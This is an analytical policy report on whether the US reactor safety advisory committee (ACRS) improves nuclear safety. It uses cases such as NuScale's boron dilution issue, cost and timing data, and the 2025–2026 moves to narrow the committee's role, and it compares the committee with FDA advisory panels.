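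David Petti, the committee's vice chairman, told the commissioners that the two reviews are "not duplicative". He said the staff check compliance with the rules, whereas the committee starts from what any reactor must do to be safe, such as control the chain reaction, remove heat and contain radioactive material. Using different methods may well make the two reviews less likely to miss the same problems, but Petti was describing how the committee works. The evidence on whether its method finds different hazards is in its letters.

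### Three early interventions

In 1959 the ACRS reviewed a plant at Piqua, Ohio, that would be cooled by an organic liquid instead of water. The committee wrote that it could not consider the project free of "undue public hazard" without a more substantial containment system, the barrier that holds in radioactive material after an accident. The applicant accepted the recommendation. This is one of the most direct links in the record between the committee's advice and a plant's hardware, although the AEC's staff might have demanded the same thing.

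The committee's 1964 review of the Connecticut Yankee plant raised the possibility that pressure inside the reactor could eject a control rod, one of the rods that absorb neutrons and limit the chain reaction. Suddenly losing a rod would make the reactor's power jump. According to Bowen and colleagues, this concern led to design changes in large water-cooled reactors generally.

In 1966 the committee observed that too little attention had gone to planning for emergencies. The regulator eventually set minimum requirements for emergency plans, but the longer the gap between a committee letter and a rule, the more likely it is that something else prompted the rule.

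All three examples come from people looking back at the committee's achievements. Bowen and colleagues take the 1966 case from *The Enduring Legacy of ACRS*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, whom ACRS's *Summary Report and Certified Minutes* (2026) lists among the committee's staff. Richard Meserve, one of Bowen's co-authors, used to chair the NRC. Such authors know where to find the committee's successes, and those successes may be real, but we can't tell from a list of them how many reviews it took to produce each one.

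### Boron in the NuScale reactor

A more recent case is much better documented. In December 2016 NuScale Power, an American company, applied for certification of a small reactor. The most troublesome safety question concerned boron, which is dissolved in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and limit the chain reaction.

In NuScale's design, water heats up in the core, rises through a central chimney (the *riser*), then cools and sinks through the space around it (the *downcomer*) back to the bottom of the core. If the emergency cooling system starts, valves open and steam escapes into the containment vessel, where it condenses and flows back into the reactor. Boron mostly stays behind when water boils, as salt does, so after some hours the core holds plenty of boron but the water in the downcomer has almost none.

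This is safe as long as the water stays where it is, and an engineer who checked only the core would find nothing wrong. But if something quickly pushes a large mass of cold downcomer water into the core, the boron concentration there falls. Cold water also slows neutrons better, which makes them more likely to split uranium. The chain reaction could then restart fast enough to damage the fuel. Engineers call this a reactivity insertion accident.

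**Who raised it first.** NRC staff knew about the general danger of boron dilution. In a question that NuScale reprinted with its answer, they asked for proof that the core would stay cool in the worst dilution event, citing an older safety issue about unborated water entering a reactor after a small leak. In October 2019 they examined NuScale's data on how boron mixes and evaporates. The committee had also listed boron dilution as a topic for close review, in a plan that the NRC published.

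One staff member, senior engineer Shanlai Lu, seems to have gone further. In 2018 he identified a passive system for injecting boron, according to NRC's *Implementation Guidance for NCP*, the file on a formal objection he made two years later. The file doesn't show whether he was already thinking of the downcomer.

The downcomer problem is easier to date. Lu's branch chief wrote in NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation* that NuScale recorded errors in its analysis on 27 February 2020, "following ACRS meetings noting the downcomer dilution phenomena". She was defending the staff's review against Lu's objection, so she had little reason to overstate the committee's role. A staff engineer's report, NRC's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation*, attributes changes in NuScale's emergency cooling design to comments the committee made on 18 February.

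On this evidence, the committee was the first to press the downcomer problem in a way that made NuScale act, although it did not discover boron dilution.

NuScale's changes reduced dilution before emergency cooling starts, but the same engineer pointed out that they did little about dilution afterwards. José March-Leuba, the committee's lead member on the issue, objected that the new arrangement needed ten valves to work without fail. He called them "10 single failure points", as quoted in Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*. In June 2020 the committee told the NRC that it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until the issue was resolved.

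Lu filed his objection in early July and presented his concerns to the committee on 8 July. He had calculated that if only 95% of the borated fluid returned to the core, the chain reaction would restart after 20 hours with every control rod inserted, or after nine hours with one rod stuck. His branch chief replied that boiling would mix the water thoroughly. She added that pumping diluted water into the core would take several deliberate mistakes by operators, which this part of the safety analysis does not have to cover. The official who ruled on the objection agreed with her, and Lu did not withdraw it.

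On 29 July the committee concluded that companies could build and run the NuScale reactor without undue risk to the public, but it asked to review a recovery strategy for boron dilution, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. In October, March-Leuba wrote in a memo published by the NRC that nobody could rule out fuel damage without a detailed analysis. He wanted that analysis done before the NRC licensed a plant.

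In 2022 NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version, with each module producing 77 megawatts of electricity instead of 50. The design the ACRS reviewed had a supply of boron oxide pellets and holes at several heights in the riser to let water pass into the downcomer. In May 2025 the committee found that NuScale's changes had dealt with the boron risk and recommended approval.

This is strong evidence that a committee can change a design, since the applicant admitted an error after a committee meeting and then introduced new hardware. It is weaker evidence that the staff would have missed the hazard. Lu had the idea of adding boron in 2018, although the resemblance doesn't prove that his idea led to the pellets. The committee may have given the problem more weight than one engineer could against his own managers. It was not just repeating his objection, because it raised its concerns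 before he filed.

The amount of harm avoided is uncertain too, because the hazard that the committee's persistence removed may have been serious or very remote. Lu estimated the frequency of core damage at between once in 30,000 years and once in 3 million years of operation, but his branch chief thought the staff's safety findings were sound without the later changes.

### Palisades and the chairman's two examples

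The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in May 2022, and its owner then decided to reopen it. No closed American nuclear plant had ever reopened. Cracks in the steam generator tubes were a particular worry. These tubes carry hot, radioactive water from the reactor and pass its heat to a separate supply of water, so a crack can let radioactive water leak into that supply.

The ACRS discussed the restart in public on 3 September 2025, and Michigan residents called in with concerns. In a letter later that month, the committee found the restart plan sound but warned that conditions particular to Palisades might have increased the cracking. It advised the staff on how to handle this and promised to monitor the plant's first period of operation. The advice was specific, but Bowen and colleagues do not report what the staff did differently because of it.

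The meeting may also have added value by reassuring people who distrusted the NRC. Petti told the commissioners that members of the public who listen in are nearly always appreciative, because they hear the committee challenge both the applicant and the staff. He is not a neutral judge, and those who call in may not be typical of the public. Public access is easier to measure. In the four fiscal years for which Bowen and colleagues found figures, 55% of ACRS meetings were fully open, 38% were partly closed, and 7% were closed.

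At the June 2026 session, NRC chairman Ho Nieh gave two examples to "highlight the value that this Committee adds". The first was the committee's review of a strategy from the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, for keeping fuel in reactors longer. Heavily used fuel can break into fragments and spill out if a pipe bursts and the reactor loses its cooling water. The institute argued that the largest pipes would develop detectable leaks long before they broke, and that after smaller breaks the metal tubes around the fuel would stay too cool to burst. It concluded that plants could leave fuel spillage out of their analysis of these accidents.

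The ACRS minutes summarise the committee's letter of 28 April 2026, in which it agreed with the staff on large breaks, smaller breaks and reactor components other than pipes, and recommended that the staff issue their evaluation. The minutes list no change that the committee asked for.

The review therefore seems to have duplicated the staff's analysis, though it may have reassured the commissioners. The strategy drops an accident that part of the safety analysis has long included, and a commissioner might reasonably want a second opinion before agreeing to that. Nieh's praise suggests he found the review useful, but he didn't claim it changed the outcome.

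His second example was the committee's "very thoughtful comments" on Part 57, a proposed set of licensing rules for very small reactors. When he introduced it, he did not name a provision that the comments had changed. Three days later, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) recorded that the Commission had no instructions for the staff after the meeting. The final text of the rule will be better evidence of what the committee changed than his praise is.

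ACRS's letter the following month, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), better shows what the committee can find in a draft rule. The committee supported the rules overall but questioned a claim in the staff's guidance that meeting the NRC's existing requirements "inherently" provides enough layers of protection. It wrote that this was true of large water-cooled reactors, because the NRC had built its requirements around their weaknesses, but not obviously true of reactors with new coolants and little operating history.

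The committee also noticed that guidance on estimating a plant's worst-case radiation dose did not clearly cover a runaway chain reaction that the control rods fail to stop. In some very small reactors, this could release more energy and do more harm than a loss of cooling. Both comments concern assumptions that the staff had carried over from older technology. A reviewer with a different starting point ought to be most useful for catching such assumptions. It is too early to say whether the staff would have corrected them anyway, because they had not yet heard from the public.

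### Reviews without a recommendation

Bowen and colleagues provide a short but complete run of cases, which is a better guide to how often the committee changes something than a selection of memorable ones. Since 2000 the NRC has issued six early site permits, which approve a location for a reactor before the company commits to building one. The ACRS reviewed all six and recommended action on one, the permit for Grand Gulf in Mississippi.

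There the committee wanted the staff to be more explicit about explosions from transport accidents on the Mississippi River. In response to the committee's letter, the staff asked the applicant for more information and analysis and included the results in their final evaluation. Bowen and colleagues do not report that this changed the site or any condition of the permit, so even this finding may have done more to improve the explanation than the plant.

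One in six is a low rate, but six cases are too few for a reliable estimate. If they were a random sample of such reviews, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to 64%. A review might also be uneventful because the staff did good work, perhaps because they knew the committee would examine it.

The committee commented more on the eight combined licences that the NRC has issued since 2000, each of which allows a company to build and operate a plant. It made numerous recommendations on the application for Vogtle in Georgia. The applicant revised its application to address one about uncertainty in measuring the reactor's power. Another concerned debris inside the containment, and the staff explained why they would handle it differently. On the South Texas application, the staff agreed that existing guidance did not address a problem the committee had raised with the analysis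 of fire hazards.

Vogtle was the first project licensed to use its reactor design. Fermi 3 in Michigan was the first for another design, and the committee raised four issues there, including how to protect equipment from objects thrown by tornadoes. It made no recommendations on William States Lee, the fourth project to use Vogtle's design, or on North Anna 3, the second to use Fermi 3's.

This pattern suggests that the committee finds the most problems when a design is new. However, part of the difference arises because, under NRC rules, the committee does not re-examine a shared design for each new application, so it has little chance of finding design flaws in those later reviews.

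Some reviews raise questions to be resolved at a later licensing stage. The committee recommended construction permits for two test reactors, Hermes and Hermes 2, without any change to the staff's evaluations. It also listed questions that the developer, Kairos Power, would have to answer before it could get an operating licence. Both reviews would count as zero in a tally of changes at the permit stage, even if answering those questions later revealed a serious fault.

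### What the 85% acceptance rate measures

The committee's own figures look far more impressive. In its report for the 2023 fiscal year, the ACRS stated that the NRC had implemented or would implement about 85% of that year's recommendations fully and the rest partly, which means it rejected none outright. Bowen and colleagues cite the 85% figure as a sign that the recommendations are meaningful.

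The acceptance rate fits that reading, but it fits others equally well. Suppose two committees each make 100 recommendations, and their regulators adopt 85. The first regulator had already planned to do 80 of those 85, so the advice changed what it did in five cases. The second had planned only 20, so the advice changed what it did in 65. Both committees can report an acceptance rate of 85%, though the second had 13 times as much effect as the first.

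The 2023 figure also depends on what counts as a recommendation. The committee's letter on the fuel strategy listed "The staff's SE should be issued" among its conclusions and recommendations, referring to the safety evaluation the staff had already written. The staff can adopt such advice by doing what they intended to do anyway. If the figure includes recommendations of this kind, it partly measures how often the committee agreed with the staff.

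The figure also includes changes that were promised but not finished, and it counts a clearer sentence the same as a new safety system. A committee could raise the figure by dropping advice it expected the staff to refuse. Nothing suggests that the ACRS does this deliberately, but its members now talk to the staff throughout a review and might soften a point without meaning to.

Petti gave an example of advice that would lower the rate. A developer with a new type of reactor and no operating experience wanted to depart from accepted design criteria, which are basic safety requirements for reactors. The committee called this unwise for the first reactor of its kind, but the staff disagreed. Petti said the staff could still refuse the developer's approach later, but he thought it better to settle the matter early. If the committee was right, this rejected advice may be more useful than many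 accepted suggestions about wording.

A more informative measure would be the changes between the staff's draft and final evaluations that resulted from the committee's letter. The NRC publishes many of the documents needed to identify these changes, but doing so would require care because managers and lawyers also revise the draft after the committee sees it. The measure would also miss anything the staff fixed before they wrote the draft.

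The committee does not yet have a working measure of its performance. Its chairman, Gregory Halnon, told the commissioners that it had tried to devise performance indicators but that the cases differed too much from one another. For now it judges itself by whether it meets its deadlines and by what the staff, the commissioners and others think of its work. Halnon planned to have observers check later in 2026 whether members were following the committee's new methods, which would test how the committee works rather than its effect on safety.

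Evidence of what the committee changes is becoming harder to collect. Halnon said that members now settle some questions in a one-hour phone call instead of a subcommittee meeting. He sees no reason to put an issue on the committee's docket if the staff have already resolved it. This saves everyone time, but a hazard that a member raises and the staff fix by phone may never appear in a letter, and neither may a question that repeated the staff's work. A short log of who raised each point, and whether the staff were already handling it, would let the NRC distinguish new contributions from duplication.

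## What committee review costs, and the US decision to narrow it

Without such a log, the dates that the NRC publishes for each application are the best guide to how long the committee's reviews take. In their Columbia University study, Bowen and colleagues used those dates to analyse new reactor permits and licences issued since 2000. They measured the time from when the NRC staff finished an advanced draft of their safety evaluation to when the committee issued its letter. They compared this with the length of the whole process, from when the NRC accepted the application to when it granted the permit or licence.

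| | Draft evaluation to committee letter | Whole process | Committee's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permits (average of 6) | 2.4 months | 45 months | 5.3% |
| Combined licences (average of 8) | 2.5 months | 85 months | 2.9% |
| Hermes construction permit | 3.1 months | about 24 months | 12.7% |
| Hermes 2 construction permit | 1.4 months | about 14 months | 9.8% |

By this measure, committee review takes up a small part of a long process. Even if the committee had answered every draft on the day it arrived, the average combined licence would have taken more than 82 months.

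The committee's share is largest for the two Hermes test reactors, at an average of about 11%. Its letter on Hermes 2 took less time than its average letter on a site permit or combined licence, but the rest of the process was also much faster, so the committee's few weeks made up more of it. The committee spent about 19 hours in subcommittee meetings on Hermes 2, down from 53 on the first Hermes, which uses the same type of reactor.

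### The Grand Gulf delay

One much slower case raises the average for early site permits. For five of the six permits, the committee's letter came an average of 1.6 months after the draft, or about 3.5% of the total time. The sixth permit was for Grand Gulf, where the committee asked the staff to say more about explosions on the Mississippi. Judging from the averages, that letter took more than six months, or 16% of a process that lasted about 40 months. The share rises to 24% if the 3.7 months the staff then took to finish their evaluation are also attributed to the committee.

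Most of those 3.7 months probably weren't due to the recommendation. The staff took an average of 2.7 months to finish the other five permits, on which the committee recommended nothing, and one of those took 5.2 months. The recommendation may therefore have added only about a month. It came from the slowest of the six reviews.

Combined licences show a similar pattern. The staff published their final evaluation 1.9 months after the committee's letter for Fermi 3, where the committee raised four issues, and 7.6 months after the letter for William States Lee, where it had no recommendations. Bowen and colleagues put the average for this stage at 10.9 months, but their figures for the eight projects average 4.3 months.

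### What the dates leave out

The time from draft to letter is only a rough measure of delay. It overstates the delay if staff use the wait to improve their draft, or if something else is holding up the application. Each project also needs an environmental review, and the final hearing stage can't begin until both reviews are complete. A faster committee letter therefore saves no time if the environmental review finishes last.

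The measure can also understate the delay, because the committee does much of its work before the measured period begins. The committee held 22 subcommittee meetings on the South Texas application and sent interim letters about earlier drafts for both South Texas and North Anna. An applicant's own changes can also lengthen the process, which makes the committee's share of it look smaller. North Anna's owner, Dominion, applied in 2007, switched to another reactor design in 2010 and switched back in 2013.

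The committee's share of review time is likely to grow because the NRC now works to much tighter deadlines. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the most complex applications, including most of those for new reactor designs, usually have an 18-month schedule, and simpler ones, including early site permits, usually have 12 months. At its old pace, the committee would take 2.5 months (14%) of an 18-month schedule and 2.4 months (20%) of a 12-month one. An applicant would notice the committee's part in a one-year process, even if they might not in a seven-year one. However, the committee set that pace under much looser schedules, and the Hermes 2 letter suggests that it can work faster.

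### The price of a letter

The financial cost is harder to estimate because the ACRS publishes its total spending but not the cost of each review. Bowen and colleagues found spending figures for four fiscal years and divided each by the number of reports that year.

| Fiscal year | Spending | Reports | Average cost per report | Full-time-equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $6.0 million | 30 | $200,000 | 33 |
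| 2017 | $6.3 million | 29 | $217,000 | 30 |
| 2020 | $5.5 million | 30 | $183,000 | 25 |
| 2023 | $5.4 million | 22 | $245,000 | 23 |

The resulting range, $183,000 to $245,000, is a crude guide to what any one review costs. A report on a single technical method may need only one subcommittee meeting and one full meeting. Between 2016 and 2020, the committee discussed NuScale at 40 meetings and wrote 27 reports related to its first design. At the average cost per report, those 27 would have cost between $5 million and $6.6 million.

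The average is also a poor guide to what the NRC would save by dropping a single review. In 2023 about 73% of the committee's budget paid for its federal staff and 15% paid its members, who received about $70,000 each on average. Salaries stay the same when the committee writes one fewer report. Over a longer period the NRC can employ fewer people, and between 2014 and 2023 the number of reports fell by 27% and the number of staff by 30%.

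The largest gap in the data is the time that people outside the committee spend on its work. NRC staff prepare presentations, attend meetings and answer questions, and the agency charges applicants for that work. Applicants also pay their own engineers to prepare and travel. When Bowen and colleagues asked for the staff hours spent on recent construction permits, the NRC replied in November 2025 that it had no figures at that level of detail. Bowen and colleagues think these costs may be as large as the committee's own budget, or larger. If they equaled that budget, the average report would cost twice as much as the table suggests.

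Meserve, Bowen and Ponangi, who wrote the study, have ties to both sides of the debate. Meserve chaired the NRC, so he has used the committee's advice and may be inclined to defend a system he once ran. Bowen is a former fellow of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which has called for fewer committee reviews, and Ponangi is a current one. These ties matter more for their judgement that the reviews have been worthwhile than for the dates, which anyone can check against NRC records.

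### The case that the reviews are redundant

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has called the reviews lengthy and often redundant, with "a high administrative burden on the industry for low safety value" (quoted by Bowen and colleagues). It wants Congress to end them for combined licences that use an approved design.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) wanted the Commission to direct the committee towards novel and safety-significant issues. It also saw duplication within the committee, and recommended merging subcommittee and full committee meetings that cover the same material. The committee has already done something similar for licence renewals. After eight reviews, it dropped the subcommittee meeting and shortened the full committee's session, which cut the time that applicants and NRC staff spent with the committee by two-thirds.

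Supporters of the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, a bill now before Congress, argue that the committee's original purpose has faded. In *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, Rep. Harshbarger's office says the committee was essential in 1957, when the regulator had little technical capacity, but that the NRC has since built up plenty of expertise. The office warns that treating every application alike could create "a procedural bottleneck" and delay the committee's work on new technology.

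The time data don't support the claim that the reviews have been lengthy, at least compared with the rest of licensing. The claim that they are redundant is more convincing for the repeat designs the institute targets, such as William States Lee and North Anna 3, where the committee made no recommendations. But these reviews were also among the lightest, each needing only one or two subcommittee meetings that totaled 12 to 17 hours. Ending such reviews would save little, though probably not much would be lost. NuScale's review took far more of the committee's time, and the committee's questions led to changes in the reactor.

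The administrative burden may well be high, but nobody can check this without the missing figures on hours spent. The institute's members must know roughly how much time their engineers spend preparing for the committee, and publishing those figures would make a better argument than asserting that the burden is high.

The point about in-house expertise is weaker than it was a few years ago. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC is losing staff at an unusually high rate. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. A less experienced staff is more likely to miss something, which makes a second review more useful. But the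 remaining staff also have less time to answer the committee's questions.

The worry about a bottleneck is more persuasive. Committee members can work at most 130 days a year, so nine members have 1,170 days between them, compared with 1,820 when there were 14. Reviewing routine licence renewals leaves them less time for reactors cooled by molten salt. That is a good reason to let the committee skip routine cases, but it doesn't settle who should choose which cases to skip.

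### From the executive order to the 2026 rule

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reduce the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum needed for its statutory obligations. The committee was to focus its reviews of permits and licences on issues that were "truly novel or noteworthy". Bowen and colleagues point out that the order left open who would decide which issues qualified, and how.

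The NRC soon began to waive committee reviews. Its regulations required the committee to review every application to renew a reactor's licence. A renewal typically adds 20 years to the initial 40. In July and August 2025, the NRC exempted the Perry plant in Ohio and the Clinton plant in Illinois, on the grounds that following the executive order was in the public interest.

Bowen and colleagues object to this method more than to its result. They think a regulator shouldn't keep exempting itself from its own regulations, but they also doubt that renewals still need automatic review. By July 2025 the NRC had approved 89 renewals, and its process was well established. For existing water-cooled reactors, they would assume no review was needed unless someone identified a reason for one, and would give the committee the final say.

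The committee has also been declining some reviews. The ACRS opened its July 2026 meeting with a statement that, since the order, it focuses on activities "necessary to fulfill its statutory obligations". Of the seven technical and guidance documents it considered at that meeting, it asked to review two in full and one in part, declined three, and postponed its decision on the last until after public comment (Bailey, 2026, *July 2026 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) Full Committee Meeting*).

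The committee chose to review a new chromium coating for fuel cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. It also wanted to examine the parts of an analysis method relevant to the BWRX-300, a reactor design whose cooling water circulates naturally. It declined to review a report on what counts as preconstruction work for that reactor.

The committee's reasons are often too brief to be useful. It agreed to review an extension of a Westinghouse method for analysing loss-of-coolant accidents because the extension addressed "a unique, novel, or noteworthy topic". It declined to review a supplement on how crushed fuel-assembly grids affect fuel temperatures in the same kind of accident because the supplement did not. An outsider can't tell from those reasons why only the first document qualified. But the committee made the choice itself, and Bailey asked for no response from the NRC's managers.

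In November 2026 the NRC moved to write a narrower role for the committee into its regulations. The Vanguard USA reports that the direct final rule published on 17 November ends the automatic referral of licence renewals and the committee's three-yearly review of the NRC's safety research. The rule also deletes language that allowed the agency to refer changes to existing permits and licences. The Commission can still ask the committee for a particular review or study.

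The NRC also listed subjects it considers unrelated or tangential to a plant's safety, including physical security and offsite emergency preparedness. The committee's supporters may find the exclusion of emergency preparedness odd, because they count the committee's 1966 warning about emergency planning among its successes.

Reviews of new reactors will continue because the Atomic Energy Act requires them, and the NRC can't change that by rule.

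### How much the rule saves

The NRC estimates that the rule will save $16.1 million in total, according to American Nuclear Society figures reported by The Vanguard USA. That is $354,018 a year at a 3% discount rate, or $390,058 at 7%, so the total appears to cover more than 40 years. The annual saving is about 7% of the committee's 2023 spending, or roughly the average cost of two reports. None of it comes from the rule's seven-member minimum, because the committee already operates with nine members.

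These savings have to be weighed against whatever the discontinued reviews would have found. On the NRC's figures, those reviews would pay for themselves if they prevented a loss of $4 million once every ten years. It is unclear whether they would. Bowen and colleagues count the licence renewals but don't report what the committee's reviews of them changed.

### Whether objections could stop it

The NRC used a fast procedure for changes it considers uncontroversial, so significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026 could stop the rule from taking effect in February. News coverage has not reported that any objection has stopped it.

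Even a successful objection might only delay the change. The NRC (2026) received eleven comments on an earlier direct final rule that was due to take effect that January. It judged some of the comments on its aircraft impact requirement, which concerns the risk of a plane hitting a reactor, to be significant and adverse, so it removed that provision from the rule. But Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reports that the NRC brought the change back in April, after responding to several of the objections. The requirement will end in April 2027 unless the NRC extends it. Critics of the ACRS rule might similarly win a fuller explanation and a few months' delay. The NRC has already published a companion proposed rule and will also consider comments on that.

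### What the House bill would add

Keith reports that the House passed the Reform Act in the week of 9 November 2026. The Act would go further than the rule because it would change the law itself. According to Rep. Harshbarger's office, the committee would review a licence application only if the NRC decided it should. The committee could recommend safety issues for further review but could not insist on examining them.

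Together, the executive order and the bill could have a much larger effect than either would alone. The order limits the committee to what the law requires, and the bill would remove the legal requirement to review new reactors. Bowen and colleagues warned that a change of this kind could greatly reduce or even end the committee's reviews, including where its advice was needed.

### Who decides that a case is novel

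Most people in this debate agree that the committee should be able to skip some applications. They disagree about whether the committee or the regulator whose work it checks should choose which ones.

The same argument came up in 1962, when Congress was deciding which changes to existing licences the committee should review. The committee's chairman, Frank Gifford, said it did not want to check "every nut and bolt on a reactor". But he didn't think anyone could yet judge the safety consequences of even fairly small changes, and he wanted the committee to see all the substantial ones. Loren Olson, an AEC commissioner, thought the agency got "a little something extra" by letting the committee sort the cases itself. He expected the AEC to keep sending the committee every change, even though the bill would let the AEC choose.

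In the early 1970s a surge of applications raised the question again, this time for new reactors. In 1974 the AEC proposed that the committee review only the applications the agency referred to it. A year later the newly created NRC proposed that the committee choose which applications to review, though the Commission could also request a review. The committee's members unanimously supported the 1975 proposal, but Congress adopted neither.

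| | Who decides whether the committee reviews a new reactor | What the other body can do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law since 1957 | Neither: review is mandatory | — | In force |
| AEC proposal, 1974 | The AEC | — | Congress did not adopt it |
| NRC proposal, 1975 | The committee | The Commission can request a review | Congress did not adopt it |
| Reform Act, 2026 | The NRC | The committee can recommend issues | House passed it; Senate has yet to act |
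| Bowen and colleagues, 2026 | The committee | NRC staff can discuss the need for a review early on | Proposal |

Under the 1975 proposal, an application would escape review only if both bodies thought it was routine. One that needed review could still escape it if both bodies had the same blind spot. But under the 1974 proposal or the Reform Act, a single misjudgement by the regulator would be enough to let such an application through without review.

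The best argument for letting the regulator choose cases is that a committee might pick too many. It doesn't have to meet the NRC's deadlines or pay the applicant's bills, and a longer list of reviews helps to justify its budget. So far the ACRS hasn't behaved this way. Its members supported a bill in 1975 that would have let them decline work, and in July 2026 they declined three of the seven documents they considered. But a committee under less pressure might take on more. In 2026 the members were choosing under an executive order, and the commissioners control appointments to the committee. In April, as Safford recorded, the committee needed the Commission's approval even to advertise for a new member.

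Bowen and colleagues think the regulator is the wrong body to choose what the committee reviews. The commissioners have a narrower range of technical expertise than the committee, so they would probably rely on advice from their staff, who may prefer not to have their own work examined. Bowen and colleagues also worry about political pressure. A separate executive order in February 2025 made the NRC's actions subject to White House review, and the administration later fired a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. A Trump administration staffer also reportedly told the agency to "rubber stamp" reactor designs that the Energy Department had already approved. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, confirmed the remark to Congress and said he had pushed back. A commissioner under such pressure might find it easier not to request a review than to overrule a critical letter,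 because without a review the public would have no letter to read.

A proposal from Idaho National Laboratory could also make the committee's work less visible. It would delete the section of the law that requires the committee to review new reactors and publish its reports on them. Congress added the publication requirement after the AEC kept its advisers' 1956 warning secret. Bowen and colleagues aren't sure that the laboratory intended to remove it.

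Novelty is also an imperfect guide to where the committee will find problems, no matter who judges it. NuScale's boron problem would easily have passed a novelty test, but Grand Gulf might not have, because explosions on a busy river are a familiar hazard. The word "noteworthy" could cover such a case, but only if whoever chooses what the committee reviews already suspects a problem.

Bowen and colleagues suggest returning to something like the 1975 proposal. The committee and the NRC staff would meet early to discuss whether a review was worthwhile, and the committee would have the final say. They also suggest a version that wouldn't require a change in the law. The committee could take a first look at each application and, if it saw no need for a detailed review, tell the Commission so in a letter. For example, if the owner of the Vogtle plant wanted to add another reactor of the same design,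 the committee would already have reviewed both the design and the site, so the letter could be very short.

Letting the committee choose what to review would probably lead to some unnecessary reviews. Based on past figures, each might take a couple of months and cost a few hundred thousand dollars, plus hours that nobody has counted. If the regulator chose instead, some of that expense would be avoided, but if it wrongly decided that a new reactor was routine, a hazard could remain in the plant for decades.

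## How often a drug regulator follows its committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already decides which applications its outside experts review, a choice the Reform Act would give the NRC. When the FDA consults these experts, they usually vote in public on a clear question, such as whether to approve a drug. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of votes with the FDA's later decisions and count how often they match.

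Canen and Iaryczower (2024) describe how FDA advisory committees work in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*. A committee typically has nine permanent members and meets a few times a year, and the FDA can add temporary members who know the subject. FDA scientists and the company present their evidence, and the members question them. The members then vote simultaneously and explain their votes, but the FDA is free to ignore the result.

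### Counting the matches

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compares committee votes with the FDA's later actions, using one voting question from each of 376 meetings held from 2008 to 2015 on drugs and other medical products. The FDA went against its advisers 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, it was stricter than they were.

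*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019) gives the counts behind these percentages. The FDA was stricter than its committees 62 times and more lenient 21 times. Forty-eight of the stricter decisions concerned new products, and the FDA later approved 29 of those products.

By contrast, when the FDA disagreed with its committees about safety measures, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product, it was usually less restrictive than they were. The committees voted on 27 of these measures. The FDA went against 13 of the votes, and in 12 of those cases it did not take a recommended safety step within a year. Withholding a new drug or a new warning leaves things as they are. Audrey Zhang, the lead author, suggested to BioWorld (2019) that the agency might be protecting its credibility.

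Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, followed decisions for longer. They found 409 meetings of drug committees between 2010 and 2021, and compared 298 votes with what the FDA had done by 30 November 2022. The FDA's actions matched 262 of the votes, or 88%. On safety measures, they matched 23 of 26. Some of the inaction that Zhang and colleagues counted may therefore have been delay rather than refusal, although the two studies covered different meetings.

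For new drugs, Daval and colleagues also checked the regulator's position one year after each vote. The regulator appears more cautious than its committees at one of the two dates and less cautious at the other.

| New drugs | One year after the vote | 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable vote, and the FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Unfavourable vote, and the FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
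| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 | 5 of 25 |

The later column leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced. The FDA looks stricter than its committees after one year, as it did to Zhang and colleagues, but more lenient by 2022, because it kept approving drugs that had received favourable or unfavourable votes. The median wait for approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

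The FDA eventually approved 26 drugs that a committee had first voted against, and it took only six of them back for a second vote. An approval two years after a "no" vote doesn't necessarily mean the agency disregarded the committee, since the company may have produced better data in the meantime, but committees seldom got to see any new data.

The 88% also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance, because most votes and most decisions were favourable and would often coincide even if nobody at the FDA looked at the votes. On the 2022 figures, an agency that approved the same share of new drugs at random would have matched its committees about 62% of the time. The actual rate is well above that, so votes and decisions are clearly connected, but we can't tell from the rate whether the committees influenced the FDA.

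### Influence, prediction or the same evidence

Like the ACRS's 85% acceptance rate, the FDA's agreement with its committees doesn't show whether the advice persuaded the agency or matched what it already planned to do. Daval and colleagues raise the further possibility that the FDA arranges the meeting to get the answer it wants. The agency and the committee may also reach the same obvious conclusion from the same trial results.

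In *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, Lavertu and Weimer (2011) used approval data from 1997 to 2006 to estimate the effect of committee votes. They found that a larger share of favourable votes made the FDA more likely to approve a drug and sped up the approval of drugs and devices. This is consistent with committees influencing the FDA, but a drug with excellent data would win more votes and be approved sooner even if the committee had no influence.

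The FDA chooses the temporary members of its advisory committees. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 88 drug meetings, at which temporary members made up half the voters. The temporary members' majority matched the FDA's eventual action at 87.5% of meetings, and the permanent members' majority at 80.7%. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the study provides little evidence that the FDA picks temporary members who will agree with it, though 88 meetings are too few to rule that out.

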